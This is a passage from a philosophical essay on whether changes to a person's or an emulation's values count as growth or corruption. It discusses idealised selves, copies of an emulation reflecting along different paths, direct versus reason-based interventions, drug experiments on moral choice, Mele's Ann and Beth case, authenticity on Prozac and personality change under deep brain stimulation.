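The remaining option, using the procedure she would choose if she were idealised, is circular because we would first have to know how to idealise her. Requiring only that the resulting person approve of the procedure is far too weak a test, because someone who brainwashed her into loving paperclips could also convince her that the change was an improvement.

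A reader's comment on Gwern's outline quotes a related objection from David Enoch. It makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because a watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Realists therefore have a straightforward reason to prefer a well-informed judge, but subjectivists, who think the judge's attitudes create the standard, need another reason to prefer that judge to the person as she is.

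### Sending copies down different paths

Unlike a human, an emulation could repeat her twenties with different friends and different books. She could restart one backup a hundred times, give every copy the same information in a different order, and compare their conclusions after ten subjective years. This would let her test Railton's "if" about order.

Muehlhauser and crazy88 suggest a way to use the results, based on an idea of Nick Bostrom's. They would simulate versions of a person from different starting times and along different paths, then appoint some of them to a parliament that votes and makes deals. Each member lives only one life, so nobody needs amnesia, but no member can compare all the lives. The choice of members also matters. If most paths led to madness, a random selection would produce a mostly mad parliament. The simulated versions might also be people, with claims against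 whoever created them.

If the copies disagreed, the emulation would learn that her verdict depended on the order in which she read the books. A realist would conclude that many of the copies were wrong. A subjectivist might conclude that there was no single fact about what she would value on reflection. If the copies agreed, she could rule out the order of the books as the cause of her verdict.

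But agreement could have other causes. The copies would share a childhood, evolved tendencies, any errors in the original scan and every edit made before the backup. A hundred copies of a mind with dulled empathy might all overlook the same suffering.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is one chance in five that the original mind has a bias which leads every copy to the same wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. Otherwise, each copy has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right. A single copy's answer is then 64 per cent likely to be correct (0.8 × 0.8). If three copies all agree, the figure rises slightly, to about 66 per cent. If ten all agree, it falls:

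0.8 × 0.8¹⁰ / (0.8 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.2) ≈ 0.30.

Ten minds that each had an independent one in five chance of error would rarely all agree, so unanimity suggests a shared bias. A nine-to-one vote would be much better evidence for the majority's verdict, because the bias in this example allows no dissent. Real biases are less rigid, but even with milder ones, extra copies from the same backup would eventually add very little evidence.

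Varying the starting point would help more. The surgeon could send out one group of copies from before the edit and another from after it. If both groups came to the same view about pain, the edit would be unlikely to explain their agreement. She could also compare her copies with emulations of a nurse, or of a patient who had been through one of her operations. All these emulations would still share the biases common to human beings, which are the ones that worry the debunkers.

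### If no procedure is privileged

Carlsmith thinks idealised selves can still be useful when they disagree. He expects that hardly any of his own, whichever procedure produced them, would devote themselves to eating bricks. When nearly every plausible procedure gives the same answer, it matters less which one is best. Different people's idealised selves may also agree on some things. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that nearly everyone, if sufficiently informed, would object to being turned into paperclips, though they might never agree about pizza toppings.

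The edit that leaves a mind caring only about chess would probably fail in this way. Few copies of the woman from before the edit would recommend it, whatever books they read and in whatever order. Choosing the procedures still takes some judgement, since we have to exclude those that amount to brainwashing, but people with quite different values could agree on many of the exclusions.

The verdict on the calm surgeon would be less clear. Some of her copies might conclude that her old distress had made brief pain seem worse than it was, and others that it was the best evidence she had of what her patients were going through. If the copies stayed roughly evenly split as they learned more, she would have no verdict to defer to. She could still learn from their reasons, and might find that they disagreed partly about facts she could check with her patients.

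In such cases Carlsmith would treat the idealised selves as advisers. He describes a friend who was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to follow that self. On this view, a person partly creates her values by deciding whom to listen to, though Carlsmith says he hasn't fully worked out how such a choice can be more than arbitrary. A corrupted mind has the same freedom and could just as easily dismiss a compassionate adviser.

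Yudkowsky's greater trust in objections helps here because the advisers don't have to agree on what the surgeon should become. If many copies that had reflected separately warned against an edit, she would have good reason to delay it, even if their explanations differed. But she shouldn't treat the warning as final, since copies that began with the same prejudice might all object to losing it.

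## Does it matter whether reasons or a direct edit produced the change?

The surgeon ends up with the same attitude to her patients' pain whether she turns down her distress in an afternoon or argues with her colleagues for years. Even if an idealised judge approved of that attitude, many people would feel that years of argument were a better way to reach it. If they are right, the route matters in itself, and we should be able to explain why.

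### Three ways to love jazz

Nora Ammann, who writes about value change in people and AI systems, compares three people who come to love jazz. An enthusiastic friend takes Daniel to a concert, where he dozes off. He suspects he is missing something (Callard would call this a proleptic reason), so he listens attentively for weeks until he hears what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz, but a recommender system keeps offering videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed.

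All three now love the same harmless thing, so if Elsa's case is worse than Daniel's, the process must explain why. Ammann's criterion is self-determination, particularly the ability to slow, stop or redirect the change. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have gone to the first meetings freely, but the cult then interfered with the abilities she would have needed to leave. Finley's case falls between them. Nobody coerced Finley, but the company chose the videos with its income in mind, and compulsive watching makes it harder to step back. Ammann offers the criterion as a starting point for judging whether a change is legitimate, and leaves open whether the resulting values are good.

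A simpler proposal, that a change is illegitimate if it alters a person's brain without going through her senses, rules out too much. It rightly excludes changes caused by an iron bar through the head, but it also excludes those caused by antidepressants, and few people would object when a depressed patient regains her interest in her friends. An exception for drugs that people take voluntarily would allow too much, because a patient could take her pills voluntarily and develop a psychosis as a result.

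Ammann's own criterion has trouble with an imaginary pill that pays a million dollars and makes whoever takes it one per cent more like a murderer. Someone taking a series of these pills can stop after any of them, so she keeps the ability to correct course. But each pill makes her a little more willing to take the next, so she may never use that ability.

The criterion may also be too strict. Someone crossing a hanging bridge may be safer if she can't stop halfway, and some changes of values might be like that. If a person's present self and idealised self both approved of such a change, it might be acceptable even though nobody could interrupt it. Ammann finds this objection somewhat persuasive, but like Carlsmith she doubts that there is a single idealised self to consult. She also accepts that her criterion would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone peaceful, which is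 a lot to give up, because she thinks people who allow themselves such buttons risk much worse outcomes.

### The route into the brain

Elsa's cult used both persuasion and drugs. The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel think that using the drugs was a distinct kind of wrong. Bublitz and Merkel want the law to recognise a right to mental self-determination, much as it already recognises a right to bodily integrity (as explained in Douglas and Forsberg 2021).

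Bublitz's chapter *Why Means Matter* defines indirect interventions as stimuli that people perceive through their senses. Direct interventions, such as chemicals and electric currents, reach the brain by other routes. People can look away from a poster or argue with a speaker, but they have no comparable control over a chemical in their blood. With few exceptions, Bublitz would prohibit direct interventions without consent. He would generally permit indirect ones, especially when they count as free speech. He defends the same default ban in *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, an interview with the Open University of Catalonia (UOC).

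The philosopher Neil Levy (2016) disagrees. In *St Cross Seminar*, he argues for a parity principle, which says that only the effects on the person matter morally, not the means of changing their mind. Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, distinguishes two versions of it. The strong version relies on the idea that a mind can extend beyond the skull. If a man with a failing memory depends on a notebook, the notebook may literally be part of his mind, so tampering with it is, other things being equal, as serious as tampering with his brain. The weak version says that the two kinds of tampering are equally serious to the extent that our reasons for objecting to one also apply to the other.

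Heinrichs thinks the strong version needs an extra premise, that everything that contributes to how a mind works deserves the same protection. He doubts this. Covering the paper someone is doing sums on seems less serious than using magnetic stimulation to disable the part of her brain doing them. The weak version is harder to reject because it only requires people to state their reasons and apply them consistently. It is also enough to support Levy's modest conclusion in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* that an intervention isn't especially problematic just because it happens inside the head.

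Levy adds that indirect influences now threaten people's autonomy far more often, and far more deeply, than direct ones do. The government that manoeuvred a man into adopting a child used subliminal messages and emotional blackmail, which reached him through his eyes and ears rather than by direct action on his brain. Bublitz can reply that people have less control over messages they don't consciously notice. But that reply makes control the morally important factor, and whether an influence is direct is only a rough guide to how much control a person has. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel, whose objections Aas tries to answer, doubt that a new right is needed at all. They think that more familiar wrongs already cover these cases, and that the right would demand too much of people, who influence each other all the time.

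Whether a change came through reasons or a direct edit would be an even rougher guide for emulations. Bublitz thinks people have more control over what they perceive than over their brain chemistry, partly because evolution shaped the brain to process perceptions, whereas nobody can consciously regulate the latter. An emulation might have a password-protected panel for doing so, with an undo button, and could then control its settings better than its reaction to a clever speech.

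### Taking part in the change

Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, think the important distinction is between active and passive interventions. An active intervention works only if the person makes an effort and knows what she is doing, as in cognitive behavioural therapy. A passive one produces its effects by itself, as when surgeons implant electrodes to stimulate the brain. Most drugs fall in between.

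One worry is that passive changes are more likely to be abrupt or concealed. Someone in therapy for her temper may notice after a month that she is losing a spontaneity she values, and she can stop or hold on to that part of herself. If an operation changes her all at once, she may accept the new traits without reflection, though her earlier self would have rejected them. Some patients treated with brain stimulation do seem not to have noticed changes in their own personalities.

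Bublitz objects that effort is a poor measure. A film about refugees can change a viewer's politics with little effort on his part, while a person who has taken LSD may work hard to examine what the drug is doing to her. He thinks activity matters because it usually brings control, so we should ask about control instead. Focquaert and Schermer largely agree, but still think a passive change is more likely to interfere with a person's ability to reflect on it.

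Simon Gaus questions what Focquaert and Schermer mean by "active". Children learn from role models without knowing that anyone is trying to improve them. If an intervention is active only when the person is aware of it, most moral education is passive. If awareness isn't required, a person can take part without being able to refuse, because she can't withdraw from something she doesn't know is happening. Focquaert and Schermer reply that awareness is required, and that people don't become good at moral reasoning without paying attention. This is plausible for reasoning but less so for kindness or contempt, which children seem to pick up from the adults around them without paying much attention.

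Gaus also questions the preference for gradual change. If someone decides on the whole package in advance, none of the changes can influence her decision, whereas if she decides step by step, the earlier changes influence the later decisions. This counts in favour of version A, in which the surgeon made the entire choice while she was still anxious. In version B, by the time she weighed her colleagues' last arguments, she had already lost much of the distress she might have used to answer them.

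Gradual change lets a person learn from its early effects. Gaus doubts that this helps much in moral education, because later lessons are often quite unlike earlier ones. It would probably help more when a person adjusts a single setting, such as how much distress they feel, since a second small reduction should feel something like the first.

Gaus argues that a complete change of outlook should be easy to notice, because the person's memories of what she used to do and say would constantly clash with her new convictions. Focquaert and Schermer answer that this depends on what happens to her memories, and that she might denounce her old self and try to forget it. They recommend warning people beforehand and counselling them afterwards. An emulation could keep a log it couldn't alter, but the log would help only if the emulation cared enough to read it.

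Elizabeth Shaw, a legal scholar, thinks the debate has conflated how quickly an intervention works, whether it works through the mind, and whether it gives reasons. A reckless driver may listen to the victim of a crash and change for good in one evening, and nobody fears for his autonomy. A weekly injection might increase someone's empathy so slowly that she has months to reconsider. Hypnosis works through the mind but gives its subject no reasons. Shaw thinks it matters most whether an intervention changes a person by giving her good reasons to change. An argument changes her only if her own moral reasoning accepts it, which can happen even when she would much prefer the argument to be wrong.

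Schermer and Focquaert agree with most of this, but they point out that some moral abilities don't respond to argument the way beliefs do. A man can have excellent reasons to become more empathetic but be unable to reason himself into it. He needs practice, or perhaps a drug. They consider the drug acceptable if he freely chooses the change and endorses it.

### Installing a verdict or improving the judge

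In *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer (2015) calls an enhancement direct if it aims to give people the particular beliefs, motives or behaviour that the enhancer considers right. He calls it indirect if it aims to make people more reliable at working out what is right, without telling them the answer. A drug that improved logical reasoning would be indirect in this sense, although it acts directly on the brain. In terms of edits, he is contrasting content edits with capacity edits.

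Schaefer draws on John Stuart Mill to object to large programmes of content editing. The people in charge may be wrong, and by removing disagreement they remove the means of finding out. They also make other people's reasoning pointless and put their own will in place of everyone else's. Error is a greater worry for emulations, because an operator could install the same mistake in a million copies in one night.

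The capacity edits Schaefer favours would help people reason logically, understand the concepts they use, avoid biases such as favouring evidence for what they already believe, and act on their considered judgements. Helping people act on their judgements can make them behave worse if those judgements are wrong. Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he feels sympathy for Jim and doesn't do it. With a stronger will, he would have handed Jim over. Schaefer replies that the case is memorable because it is unusual, and that considered judgements are generally better than the impulses that override them.

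If an enhancer chooses a style of reasoning because it will make people altruistic, Schaefer considers this an indirect way of installing altruism. Emotions are harder to classify, and he doubts that anyone can define good emotional functioning without first deciding which moral verdicts are correct. People with different values can share standards of logic, but there is no agreed standard for how distressed a surgeon should be.

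The surgeon's edit is therefore hard to classify. If she turned down her distress in order to sleep, she made a capacity edit that had a side effect on her values. If she did it so that brief pain would matter less to her, she used a capacity edit to install a verdict. The new setting and its effect on her patients could be the same in both cases.

John Harris and Thomas Douglas disagree about whether editing emotions could ever improve anyone morally. In 2008 Douglas proposed that people might be permitted to weaken emotions that interfere with good motives, such as an aversion to members of another race or an impulse to violence. Harris objected that virtue requires the "freedom to fall", a phrase he adapts from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, because someone who cannot do wrong deserves no credit for doing right. He also thinks a moral life requires many of the dispositions behind wickedness.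 He would rather rely on education and clearer thinking, since prejudice usually involves false beliefs that evidence can correct.

Douglas replied in 2013 that weakening an emotion need not make any action impossible. A man whose rage has faded can still hit someone, and he may be freer if the rage had kept him from thinking. Both philosophers could be right about the surgeon, because the distress that kept her careful also made her abandon operations. Reducing her distress a little might help her weigh her reasons, but reducing it a lot might keep her from noticing some of them.

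### What two drugs did to moral choices

Experiments with existing drugs suggest how an edit to a moral emotion might work. In a 2015 study, Molly Crockett and colleagues gave 175 healthy adults one of two drugs or a placebo. The drugs were citalopram, an antidepressant that affects the chemical messenger serotonin, and levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine. Each participant then made about 170 choices between fewer electric shocks for less money and more shocks for more money. The participant always kept the money, but the shocks were for the participant in half of the choices and for a stranger in another room in the other half. The researchers had matched the shocks to each person's pain threshold.

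From these choices they worked out how much money people would give up to prevent one shock.

| Drug | To spare themselves | To spare the stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | about 35p | about 44p |
| Citalopram | about 60p | about 73p |
| Levodopa | about 35p | about 35p |

A single dose of citalopram raised the price people put on a stranger's pain by about two-thirds, though nobody had given them a reason to care more. It raised the price they put on their own pain by about as much, so it seems to have increased their aversion to harm in general. People on the placebo put a higher price on the stranger's pain than on their own, and levodopa removed that difference. Neither drug changed how painful the electric shocks used in the experiment felt. The participants took only one dose, and its effects would have worn off, so their choices do not show that anyone's considered values had changed.

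In an earlier experiment, from 2010, Crockett's group found that citalopram made people more likely to condemn killing one person to save several when the killing was emotionally vivid. People on the drug also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. They were gentler with the other player but less inclined to punish unfairness. Someone who thinks we should save the greater number, or stand up to cheats, could say the drug made people worse. Crockett has since cautioned that such findings are subtler than enthusiasts for moral enhancement suggest.

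If a real drug changes both mercy and the enforcement of fairness, an emulation that adjusts one broad setting should expect similar spillover. The surgeon's memory upgrade in version C is an example.

In 2017, Jona Specker, Maartje Schermer and Peter Reiner tested whether the public thinks it matters how a moral change is produced. They asked 293 Americans to read about a thirteen-year-old who bullies a classmate and is offered a programme to increase empathy. Half read that the programme was a daily pill for four weeks, and the rest read that it was a daily video game. Some were asked to imagine their own child as the bully, and others as the victim. They were then asked whether they supported the programme, whether schools should require it, first for bullies and eventually for everybody, and whether they would take part themselves. People were significantly more troubled by the pill.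 Most who read about the pill opposed it, while those who read about the game were fairly open to it.

The aim and length of the programme were the same, so the means made the difference. But readers may have been worried about side effects, an objection Levy could accept. The game also isn't an argument, since it might train empathy by repetition without giving a child any reason to be kinder. The readers seem to have drawn their line closer to Bublitz's, which separates what comes through the senses from what doesn't, than to Shaw's.

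An older survey by Jason Riis and colleagues asked about drugs for 19 traits. People were especially unwilling to take one for empathy or kindness, and about four in ten wanted to ban such drugs for others. Support for a ban was about as high for several other traits, including mathematical ability, so people weren't objecting only to tampering with morality.

### Ann and Beth

In 1995, the philosopher Alfred Mele described a case which strongly suggests that it matters how a person came to have her values. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who freely developed her devotion to the subject. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but she cares about other things too and works less. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires specialists to study what makes Ann so productive. Without Beth's knowledge, they then give her the same values as Ann, in the same order of importance.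 Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy, and when she reflects on her new life, she endorses it wholeheartedly.

Ann and Beth now have the same values and approve of them for the same reasons. If Ann governs her own life and Beth doesn't, examining the two women as they are now couldn't reveal the difference. Mele concludes that autonomy depends partly on history. The specialists bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life and left her with values she can't in practice give up.

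Some philosophers accept the opposite conclusion. Frankfurt held that if a person identifies with what moves her, it doesn't matter how she came to be that way. Nobody chooses her genes or upbringing, and Ann's devotion has causes too. Schaefer answers a similar argument with two cases. In the first, Alex hits Ben because she dislikes him. In the second, she hits him because Carlos is using a mind-control device on her. We hold her less responsible in the second case, although both punches have causes outside her control. But Carlos's device forces Alex to act, while Beth acts on values she holds, so someone could excuse Alex and still think that Beth's devotion is now her own.

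Shaw gives an example closer to Beth's. Suppose a woman's hormone levels fall naturally, and risky behaviour becomes less attractive to her. She didn't consent to the change and may not know about it, but this doesn't necessarily make her less autonomous. If somebody secretly lowered her hormone levels to make her easier to manage, that person would have wronged her, even if she ended up the same as she would have naturally.

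So part of what seems wrong in Beth's case is the dean's behaviour, which would be outrageous even if the new values suited her perfectly. Whether the values are really hers is a separate question, and her answer could change. If she later becomes able to give up philosophy, seriously considers it and decides to stay, her devotion will rest partly on her own decision. In version C, nobody wronged the surgeon, but she could still reasonably wonder whether her new indifference to brief pain is really her own.

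### Pressing the button oneself

Someone who edits herself can't complain that another person imposed the change. Bublitz thinks that a patient who controls the settings of her own brain stimulator keeps her autonomy even though the device produces the changes. She may even gain autonomy if the device lets her adjust states of mind that she could never change by effort. Schaefer would also let people edit themselves to bring their inclinations into line with their considered judgements. He expects the results to be good on the whole, since only people with strong convictions would take the trouble.

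Mele's character Chuck is a problem for this optimism. As a young man, Chuck enjoys torturing animals, but he sometimes feels guilty and thinks of stopping. He also admires people who do as they please and despises conventional morality, so he hardens himself by being cruel more often until the guilt is gone. We blame Chuck for what he has become because he did it to himself, and he has plainly become worse. An emulated Chuck could do the same in an afternoon. Editing oneself may settle who is responsible for a change, but it doesn't show that the change is growth.

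A direct edit can also give a person less control than it seems. She may make the edit without understanding half of what it does, or someone may already have tampered with the mind that decides to make it. In the comments to *Neuroethics Symposium on Focquaert & Schermer* (2015), Schermer adds that passive interventions are easier to force on people than active ones. A guard can inject a prisoner against his will, but nobody can make him do the work of therapy. Anyone who steals the password can also make the same changes to a person's distress that a surgeon can make in an afternoon.

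Even a careful edit that a person makes to her own mind may leave her without a justification for her new view. Parker Crutchfield raised this problem for drugs that change moral beliefs. The person has a new belief but no new evidence or argument for it, and she may notice that. If the surgeon in version A asks herself why brief pain now seems less important, the only answer she finds may be that she moved a setting.

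### When learning is also an edit

Bublitz points out that every intervention, whether it is a pill or a conversation, first affects a person through some physical process in the brain. Similarly, a year of arguing with colleagues changes the numbers stored in an emulation's program, and so does an operator editing them at a keyboard. Focquaert and Schermer accept Bublitz's point and say that they care about the process that produces the change.

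Suppose an operator works out exactly which numbers version B would have produced and enters them overnight. There are then two programs that remember years of argument, but only one of them had those arguments. Ann and Beth were alike in their values, but these programs are alike in everything, so we could tell them apart only from a log kept somewhere else.

We might say that an emulation learns when its own running changes its stored numbers, and is edited when something outside writes them in. This handles most cases, but it would count hypnosis as learning, because hypnosis reaches the emulation through its simulated ears and works through its own processing, even though it gives the emulation no reasons.

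The opposite problem arises when a direct edit installs conclusions that were reached by reasoning. The surgeon could send out a copy of herself to debate pain for ten subjective years, then have the copy's conclusions written into her own program while she sleeps. The edit would come from outside, but somebody very like her would have done all the reasoning, and the copy would have reached different conclusions if it had met better counterarguments. She would have skipped the work, as the student who installed a love of opera did, but her values would still depend on reasons.

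### Had the reasons been bad

In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Douglas argues that people have a right against some actions that change their mental states through processes "insensitive to the reasons that bear on the alteration". The clearest violations are physical interventions in the brain without consent. He thinks subliminal images can also violate the right, as can loot boxes, the prizes of uncertain value that some computer games use to condition players.

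Douglas is concerned with what people do to each other, but his idea suggests that a mind could test a change in its own values by asking whether the change would still have occurred if the reasons for it had been bad. If so, the reasons didn't produce it, even if they are good.

A content edit does not respond to reasons while it is running. Software that installs a love of chess will do so whether or not chess deserves it. The decision to run the software may have responded to reasons, if the person studied the matter for months and would have refused had the case been weak. That counts for something, but whatever keeps the value in place afterwards must also respond to reasons. Suppose an emulation installs complete trust in a charity after checking its accounts, and five years later the director starts stealing. The news would probably destroy her trust if the accounts alone had won it,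 but installed trust may survive unless the edit left her able to reconsider.

We have to ask whether a capacity edit makes later verdicts more or less responsive to reasons. The surgeon has more to go on with a better memory for case histories and less with dulled empathy.

The test makes more sense if it varies the reasons in ways the person could detect, for example by giving her an argument with a mistake she is competent to find. The driver who was moved by a crash victim would have been just as moved by a good actor, but that doesn't show that reasons played no part. The test also requires someone to know which reasons are bad. People can often agree that a statistic is false or an inference is invalid, but they may disagree about how much pain matters.

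An emulation could find out what it would have thought if it had heard worse arguments, whereas humans can only guess. The surgeon could restart the backup from the beginning of version B 200 times, giving half the copies her colleagues' real arguments and the other half flawed ones. If 70 of the 100 copies that heard the real arguments came to give pain less weight, but only 15 of the others did, the quality of the arguments would explain most of the change. If the figures were 70 and 68, it would explain almost none.

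The second result is quite possible. People who see pain every day may get used to it whatever their colleagues tell them. Version B has served as the example of change through reasons, but the surgeon may simply have grown numb while the conversations were going on. Another hundred copies that performed surgery for years without discussing the subject would help show how much of the change came from getting used to pain.

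In version A, her decision responded to some reasons. If she had been sleeping well and finishing her operations, she would have left the setting alone. But the edit would have made her give pain less weight whether or not she had been exaggerating it before. It therefore passes as a way of dealing with her distress but not as a correction of her values. She could still take the question to her colleagues afterwards, but she would now feel less of what they were discussing. Version C fails more completely because no reason about pain influenced it, though the new weighting could still, by luck, be more accurate than the old one.

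Passing the test doesn't guarantee good values either. The student who argued honestly and came to despise the poor may have rejected every bad argument she could recognise. But since arguments changed her mind once, a better one might change it again. The miser with the drugged drink fails the test and is generous anyway. His friends may find it harder to talk him out of his generosity, which is good while the money helps people but bad if he starts giving it to a swindler.

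## Does being true to oneself separate growth from corruption?

One friend of the miser who woke up generous might think the drug turned him into someone else. Another, who remembers him giving away his toys as a boy, might think it uncovered a kindness that years of worrying about money had buried. Nobody should have drugged him in either case, but if the second friend is right, his new generosity seems to be his own.

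In philosophy, authenticity means living in accordance with one's true self. It looks like a convenient test for an emulation whose earlier and later selves disagree, since she could ask which values are really hers. People already give this idea some authority. Erler (2013) points out in *Authenticity and the Ethics of Self-Change* that many think doctors should respect a patient's refusal of treatment partly because the decision comes from her and not from her illness or pushy relatives.

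Erler adds that an authentic decision can still be irrational. A person's true self might also be unkind. To use authenticity as a test of moral growth, we would have to assume that true selves are good, or at least better than whatever replaces them.

### Feeling like oneself on Prozac

Much of the debate goes back to the psychiatrist Peter Kramer, whose book *Listening to Prozac* described patients who seemed to change character on the antidepressant. The best known is Tess, who had survived an abusive childhood and a failed marriage and held a senior job in a large company. An earlier drug had lifted her depression, but negotiating with union leaders still upset her, and she cried in Kramer's office at the name of a married man who had left her. On Prozac she stood up to the union, went on as many as three dates in a weekend and stopped thinking about the man. Kramer eventually took her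 off Prozac. A few months later she had no symptoms of depression, but she asked for the drug again because she was "not herself" without it.

Taken literally, this means that Tess had never been herself until she took Prozac. That would be less strange if she had been a confident woman underneath her depression since childhood. But Kramer thought the drug had done more than cure her. If so, it may have given her a new personality that she mistook for her own.

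The bioethicist Carl Elliott wrote that it would worry him if Prozac gave him a better personality, "simply because it isn't my personality". He also imagined an accountant in suburban Chicago who looks at his lawn mower and wonders whether this is all there is. A psychiatrist prescribes Prozac, and the accountant is soon at peace with his life. Elliott suspects that the accountant's unease was a fitting response to that life, and that he has lost his reason to change it.

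Elliott worries that the new traits belong to nobody in particular, and separately that the drug has removed a feeling that gave the accountant information. The second worry doesn't depend on a true self, because losing the feeling would leave him worse informed whoever he really was. It applies equally to the surgeon, whose distress may have helped her recognize when a patient had had enough.

The philosopher David DeGrazia replies that people create themselves, so a trait they choose isn't borrowed. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) set out his conditions in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*. A project of changing oneself is authentic if it is honest and autonomous. It is autonomous if the person prefers it, identifies with that preference, and did not form the preference mainly through influences they would find alienating on careful reflection. Tess can meet these conditions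 if she knows what Prozac does to her and wants to be the way she is on it, even if she was never that way before.

Erik Parens argued in *Authenticity and Ambivalence* (2005) that critics and supporters of such drugs share the ideal of authenticity and differ less than they think. He connected their disagreement with two outlooks, gratitude and creativity. People with the gratitude outlook see their character as a gift to look after and worry about losing it, while people with the creativity outlook feel responsible for making something of themselves. Parens thought most people are drawn to both, which may be why the same person can admire a singer for refusing cosmetic surgery and a shy student for turning himself into a bodybuilder.

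Kramer's stories are anecdotes, and Erler notes that systematic studies of healthy people taking antidepressants have found nothing so dramatic, though a 1998 experiment did find that healthy volunteers became less hostile and more cooperative. But an emulation wouldn't be limited to what a pill can do, so the philosophical question is more pressing for her than it was for Tess.

### Discovering a self or making one

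Erler divides theories of authenticity into two families. According to self-discovery theories, some of a person's traits help determine what an authentic life is for her, whether or not she identifies with them. She may dislike her shyness and still betray herself by pretending not to be shy. According to self-creation theories, if she doesn't identify with her shyness, it doesn't help determine how she should live.

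Few philosophers hold either view in its extreme form. It is hard to believe that people have a hidden essence that nothing can alter, or that they choose their characters from nothing. Neil Levy, who defended the parity principle about changing minds, suggests treating discovery and creation as two outlooks on life. We can accept that people's talents and dispositions suit them to some lives better than others, and that they can change, though with difficulty and never completely.

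Even moderate versions of the self-discovery and self-creation theories can disagree about a single edit. Suppose the surgeon has felt other people's pain sharply since childhood, that this drew her to medicine, and that she has come to hate the feeling. In version A she turns it down. On a theory of self-discovery, she may have removed one of the traits that made her who she was, even though she disliked it. A theory of self-creation would say she has rejected a trait she never endorsed and become more like the person she wants to be.

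Other edits reverse the verdicts. A man born with a violent temper might spend twenty years teaching himself to be gentle, only for a fault in his emulation to erase the training. Someone who thinks the true self is inborn could say that the real man had returned. On DeGrazia's view, the fault destroyed the self the man had made. Erler, who favours self-discovery, could agree with DeGrazia, because he allows that traits people have worked to acquire can be part of their true selves.

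Neither family of theories gives us a way to judge whether the values got better. Mele's character Chuck hardened himself until he could torture animals without guilt. He chose this project honestly and identified with it, so he might pass DeGrazia's test. A man who had always restrained his cruel inclinations could likewise discover his true self by giving up the effort.

People who have experienced both conditions don't agree on which is authentic either. When Ineke Bolt and Maartje Schermer interviewed adults who took medication for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, some felt more themselves on it. Others felt less like themselves, and some of these took it for work and skipped it when they could. Similarly, some people think a drunk man shows his real character, while others excuse him by saying he wasn't himself.

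### A man with two settings

Deep brain stimulation is the closest thing in medicine to an edit to the mind that can be switched off. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, and a device under the skin sends them steady electrical pulses. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and can adjust the settings after surgery.

In *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), the psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old man whose brain stimulation for severe Parkinson's disease made him manic after three years. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts. A mood-stabilising drug didn't help. Adjusting the stimulator restored his insight and judgement, but his Parkinson's symptoms then left him bedridden. His doctors could find no setting that controlled those symptoms without making him manic.

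He could live in a nursing home without the stimulation, clear-minded but physically helpless, or on a psychiatric ward with it, able to use his body fairly well but mentally impaired. When the stimulation was off, his doctors judged him competent to decide. In that state he chose the stimulation, and they had him legally committed to a ward, as he wished.

On most theories of self-creation, his choice was authentic because he made it with a clear mind, knowing what the mania had done to him. But it led to a life in which mania would drive much of what he did, and he need not have thought that the manic man was his true self. He may have preferred almost anything to lying in bed. So a person can authentically choose to live in an inauthentic state. The same could happen to an emulation. The surgeon may be entirely herself when she decides to turn down her distress, but the attitude to pain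 she ends up with may not be her own.

Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) argue that what matters is whether patients experience a change in themselves as disruptive or liberating. They point out that an illness such as anorexia may have damaged someone's identity, so a change could be welcome. This makes sense for patients whose judgement is intact. But mania often feels liberating too, and a manic patient's report of liberation has the same weakness as a mind's approval of an edit when the edit itself produced that approval.

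### How often does stimulation change people?

Cases like this appear so often in the ethical literature that Frederic Gilbert and two colleagues accused ethicists in 2018 of exaggerating the problem. Of the 64 first-hand studies they reviewed, 43 did not support a direct effect of stimulation on personality, identity or related features. They also noted that the studies reporting such changes covered 168 patients, while about 150,000 people had received implants.

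The second figure is misleading, as critics replied, because nobody had asked the other patients. In an earlier interview study by Gilbert and colleagues, 47 per cent of those asked had felt estranged from themselves in some way. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), who wanted to temper the claims about personality change rather than reject them, warned that even the trials Gilbert wanted might not show whether stimulation changes personality directly. Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can also alter mood and character, and doctors usually reduce the drugs after the operation.

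The literature still contains far more argument than measurement. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review, covered 77 publications. Of these, 65 were commentaries, literature reviews and similar papers, 10 were interview studies, and only 2 contained original quantitative data.

Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) provide the most useful study on the question of values. They followed 49 patients with Parkinson's disease at one American hospital. Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Many chose traits such as humour, optimism or friendliness. Each patient and someone close to them rated how strongly the patient showed those characteristics before the operation and six and twelve months after it. The researchers counted a change by six months as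 meaningful if it was at least one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely scores are spread.

By that measure, 4 of the 49 patients reported losing some of a characteristic they had wanted to keep, and 23 reported showing more of one. Relatives' ratings were similar, with losses in 4 patients and gains in 21. The average scores also rose. So for most of these patients, stimulation did not take away what they had most feared losing, and some may have recovered parts of themselves that the illness had weakened.

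Because the patients chose the list before surgery, they couldn't afterwards substitute their new concerns for their old ones, as they could in a simpler survey. But a list of feared losses would miss anything new, such as a taste for gambling, and the study had no comparison group without surgery. It was also too small to provide much evidence about rare disasters like the 2004 case.

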